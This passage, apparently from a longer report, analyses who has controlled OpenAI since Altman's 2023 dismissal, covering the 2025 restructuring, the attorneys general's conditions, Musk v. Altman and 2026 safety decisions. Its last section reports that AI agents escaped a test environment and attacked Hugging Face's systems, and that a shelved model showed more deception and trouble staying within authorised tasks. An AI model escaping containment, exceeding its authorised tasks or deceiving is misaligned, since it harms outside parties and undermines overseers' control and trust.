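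Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, said in January 2024 that employees had pressed for Altman's return because they thought it was the "right thing" (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'*). Altman said employees who threatened to leave had been willing to give up shares that made up most of their wealth, although Microsoft's offer had reduced that risk. According to Quartz, he also told Bloomberg that directors had asked him almost immediately to come back, and he called their decision to appoint Emmett Shear instead "real deception".

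### Implications for a critic of private power

The best-supported account is that the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer believed him, and that their poor preparation helped him return. This is compatible with a critique that blames concentrated private power, because OpenAI had made its main safeguard depend on information from the person it was meant to restrain. A more honest chief executive might still have avoided the crisis. But Sutskever doubted that better people would end up in charge, testifying that whoever controls AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power" and that a saint would find it very hard to get there.

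The safety explanation would support the critic's case better, although the evidence for it is weaker. It would mean that six unelected people were fighting over how fast to develop a technology that some of them thought could endanger everyone. Gary Marcus, a scientist who testified beside Altman in May 2023, told senators that the big technology companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us". He wanted independent scientists to examine AI systems before their release, which would have given outsiders a role regardless of who won the argument inside OpenAI.

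The board's incompetence is the explanation hardest to reconcile with a critique of private power. Experienced directors who had interviewed the witnesses and prepared a public explanation might have removed Altman and kept the company together, in which case private governance would have worked. To rule this out, the critic has to show that the staff and Microsoft would have defeated a competent board too. Altman said after his return that the board needed "some accountability too". A critic of private power could agree, but would want the directors to answer to the public, and Altman had just helped replace them with people who would work with him.

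## Who has controlled OpenAI since the crisis

Within two weeks of Altman's dismissal, several critics had argued that the crisis showed that a few private companies and individuals really govern AI. OpenAI has since changed its structure, won a major lawsuit and come under several investigations, so there is now more evidence for judging their argument.

### Two claims about private control

The London think tank Chatham House published its comment *The drama at OpenAI* on 21 November 2023, while Altman still seemed to be on his way to Microsoft. The comment said that a "tiny cadre" of technology leaders, large companies and venture capitalists controlled AI "while regulation and public oversight lags behind". It acknowledged that OpenAI had tried to shift that balance, including by supporting a Chatham House project.

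After Altman's return, MIT professors Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson concluded in *OpenAI's drama marks a new and scary era in artificial intelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) that AI's future was "firmly in the hands of people focused on speed and profits". They acknowledged that the reasons for the dismissal might never come out, but thought the most likely one was the directors' concern about Altman's commercial emphasis. They expected the new board to favour growing as fast as possible, "regardless of the consequences".

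Peter Bloom, writing in The Conversation, also saw the episode as a sign of corporate dominance, but he focused more on remedies. He argued that governments should fund AI research, especially in areas companies neglect, such as safety and transparency, and he wanted democratic forms of ownership.

These articles contain two easily confused claims. The first is that investors defeated a public-spirited board. Dunn (2023), in *OpenAI has executed its turbulent priests*, described the directors as "driven by a moral rather than a financial code", and Scientific American blamed their defeat on "a conspiracy of extremely rich people". The second is that the board was itself just a few unelected people, so the public had no say whichever side won. Lilly Irani, a professor of communication at the University of California, San Diego, came close to this in The Christian Science Monitor's *What turmoil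 over a CEO tells us about the future of AI* when she said that optimists and pessimists about technology both "miss the point about who has the voice at the table".

The claim that investors defeated the board is harder to defend. Nadella announced his job offer publicly, so "conspiracy" is the wrong word for it. The staff's threat to leave did at least as much to bring Altman back. The directors also seem to have acted mainly because they distrusted Altman.

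The claim that the public had no say does not depend on anyone's motives. It is also closer to Vaidhyanathan's idea of public failure, although he has not applied that idea to OpenAI. But the public has no say in almost any private company. Its lack of a say in OpenAI matters only if AI companies make decisions that affect everyone, as OpenAI's founders believed when they wrote its mission.

In April 2026 the socialist magazine Jacobin went further, arguing in *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT's Head Honcho* that replacing Altman would change little, because the industry would demand scale and speed "no matter who wears the industry crown". Anthropic's history gives this some support, since its founders left OpenAI reportedly worried about the pace of development and the turn to profit, but now compete with it. Still, leaders can make some difference. Emmett Shear, the board's choice in November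 2023, had spoken about slowing AI development and might have tried to do so if the staff had stayed.

### The restructuring of 2025

Altman's removal and return led OpenAI to try to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*. In December 2024 the company proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) noted that this would have left the nonprofit with no more control than any minority shareholder. The nonprofit's directors would have lost the power they had used to remove Altman.

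In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI said it needed the money because donations could never have covered the cost of computing power. GPT-3, a model from 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Google had committed $75 billion to AI development, and Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion in 2025. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer them ordinary shares, and those who did invest made their money conditional on "near-term structure changes". OpenAI warned that if it fell behind, a few powerful people and companies without a charitable mission might end up controlling AGI.

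Although the costs were real, the letter also supports the critics' argument. Investors had no vote in 2023, but by 2025 they could press for a new structure by attaching conditions to their money. This private decision, made under financial pressure, is clearer evidence of investor power than anything that happened during the five-day crisis.

The investors did not get everything in the original plan, because two public officials intervened. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024 and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations also petitioned Bonta in April 2025. The following month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributed the change to "engagement and prompting"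 by the two attorneys general, and OpenAI confirmed that it had consulted them.

The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the capped-profit subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with no cap on investors' returns. OpenAI published the division of shares, and Fortune (2025) gave a value for Microsoft's stake.

| Shareholder | Stake in October 2025 | Power over the company's board |
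|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, about $130 billion | Appoints every director and can remove any of them |
| Microsoft | About 27%, about $135 billion | Can vote with other shareholders to remove directors |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | Can vote with other shareholders to remove directors |

The foundation's power to appoint directors comes from a special class of share, separate from its 26% stake. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) points out that the foundation could sell the whole stake and still control the board. Other shareholders can dismiss directors only by a two-thirds vote, and can dismiss no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Based on October 2025 holdings, a dismissal that the foundation voted against would need support from the owners of about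 90% of the remaining shares.

Investors cannot easily remove the board. The bigger problem is that the foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review that campaigners published in October 2026, found that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. Altman is again a director of the foundation, so he helps oversee the company he runs. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, neither attorney general has a say in choosing the directors.

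Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, and that access now includes any AGI, which its earlier licence had excluded. In return, Microsoft lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, Fortune reported. OpenAI can now buy computing power elsewhere, which makes it less dependent on Microsoft than it was in 2023.

The foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, though it had held the new stake for only two months. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, also announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI.

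The foundation will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain objected that this gives the directors a reason to prefer speed when caution might serve the public better. Because the foundation depends on the company's growth for its income, it is awkwardly placed to restrain the company.

### The attorneys general's conditions

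Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring but did not formally approve it. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot serve as a director of the company.

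OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a weakening of its own rights. Senior company officials must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and a court in San Francisco settles disputes.

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", though only Delaware's voters elect her. She already had this role during the crisis, but she and Bonta now have specific promises to enforce.

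Private directors decide whether to stop a model, and the attorneys general can go to court if those directors neglect their duties. On matters other than safety and security, the mission no longer takes precedence over profit. Not For Private Gain gave lobbying as an example of a decision where the two might conflict. It called the final terms a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal, but still described the restructuring as contrary to the charity's mission.

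Other campaigners were harsher. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Weissman overlooks the dismissal of Altman, which was an attempt to impose those values. But the attempt failed, and most of the people who now hold the power sit on both boards.

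Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in this overlap, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Her coalition had wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit. It cited Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Such a transfer would have separated the charity's directors from the company, but it might also have ended their control over the company's models.

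The conditions gave the foundation a year to ensure that a second director, besides Kolter, did not sit on the company's board. About six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he also joined the safety committee.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. It is encouraging that a director said so publicly. He also urged the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and by that standard his appointment proves little until the committee acts.

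### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Snappr's *Musk v. Altman*.

Musk lost his suit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. A nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The time limit was three years. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, Fortune (2026) reported. It also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved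 the right to appeal, but the judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

OpenAI's victory therefore does not settle whether it kept its promises. The case was more useful for the evidence it made public about the crisis and other matters. Court filings showed that Altman had stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI.

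Altman held a stake in Helion Energy, a fusion company in talks to sell power to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* valued the stake at about $1.7 billion. Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo also held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, which also does business with OpenAI.

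The campaigners call this self-dealing. The stakes alone do not show that OpenAI got a bad deal, but they make Altman's statement that he owned no OpenAI shares much less reassuring, because he could still profit from the company's spending. They also expose a weakness in California's conditions, which require most of the company's directors to be independent but let the board itself decide who counts as independent.

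The court was a public check, but it relied on a rival with his own AI company to bring the case, and he sued too late for a ruling on its substance. Other public bodies have since taken up some of the evidence. The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

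### Safety decisions in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety committee already had its powers by then, but they did not prevent the attack. *OpenAI Report Card* noted that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams over about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the incident. Those were private decisions. California's attorney general provided a public check by opening an investigation, but only after the attack.

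Two months later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", September 2026) that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems reportedly included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

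Holding back a leading model is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do so is good evidence against Acemoglu and Johnson's expectation that the company would grow regardless of the consequences. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution, since it was preparing to sell shares and had strong reason to avoid another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. But this too was a private decision. OpenAI set the standards, ran the tests and judged the results, so the episode does not show whether the foundation's committee would stop a model that management wanted to release.

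In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News (October 2026), in "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents", reported that the FTC was looking into possible consumer protection violations and sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The investigation is a public check with legal force, and unlike the agreements with California and Delaware, it does not depend on OpenAI's charitable status. Its main limitation is that it examines what companies have already done, whereas the licensing agency that Altman recommended to the Senate in 2023 could have refused permission in advance.
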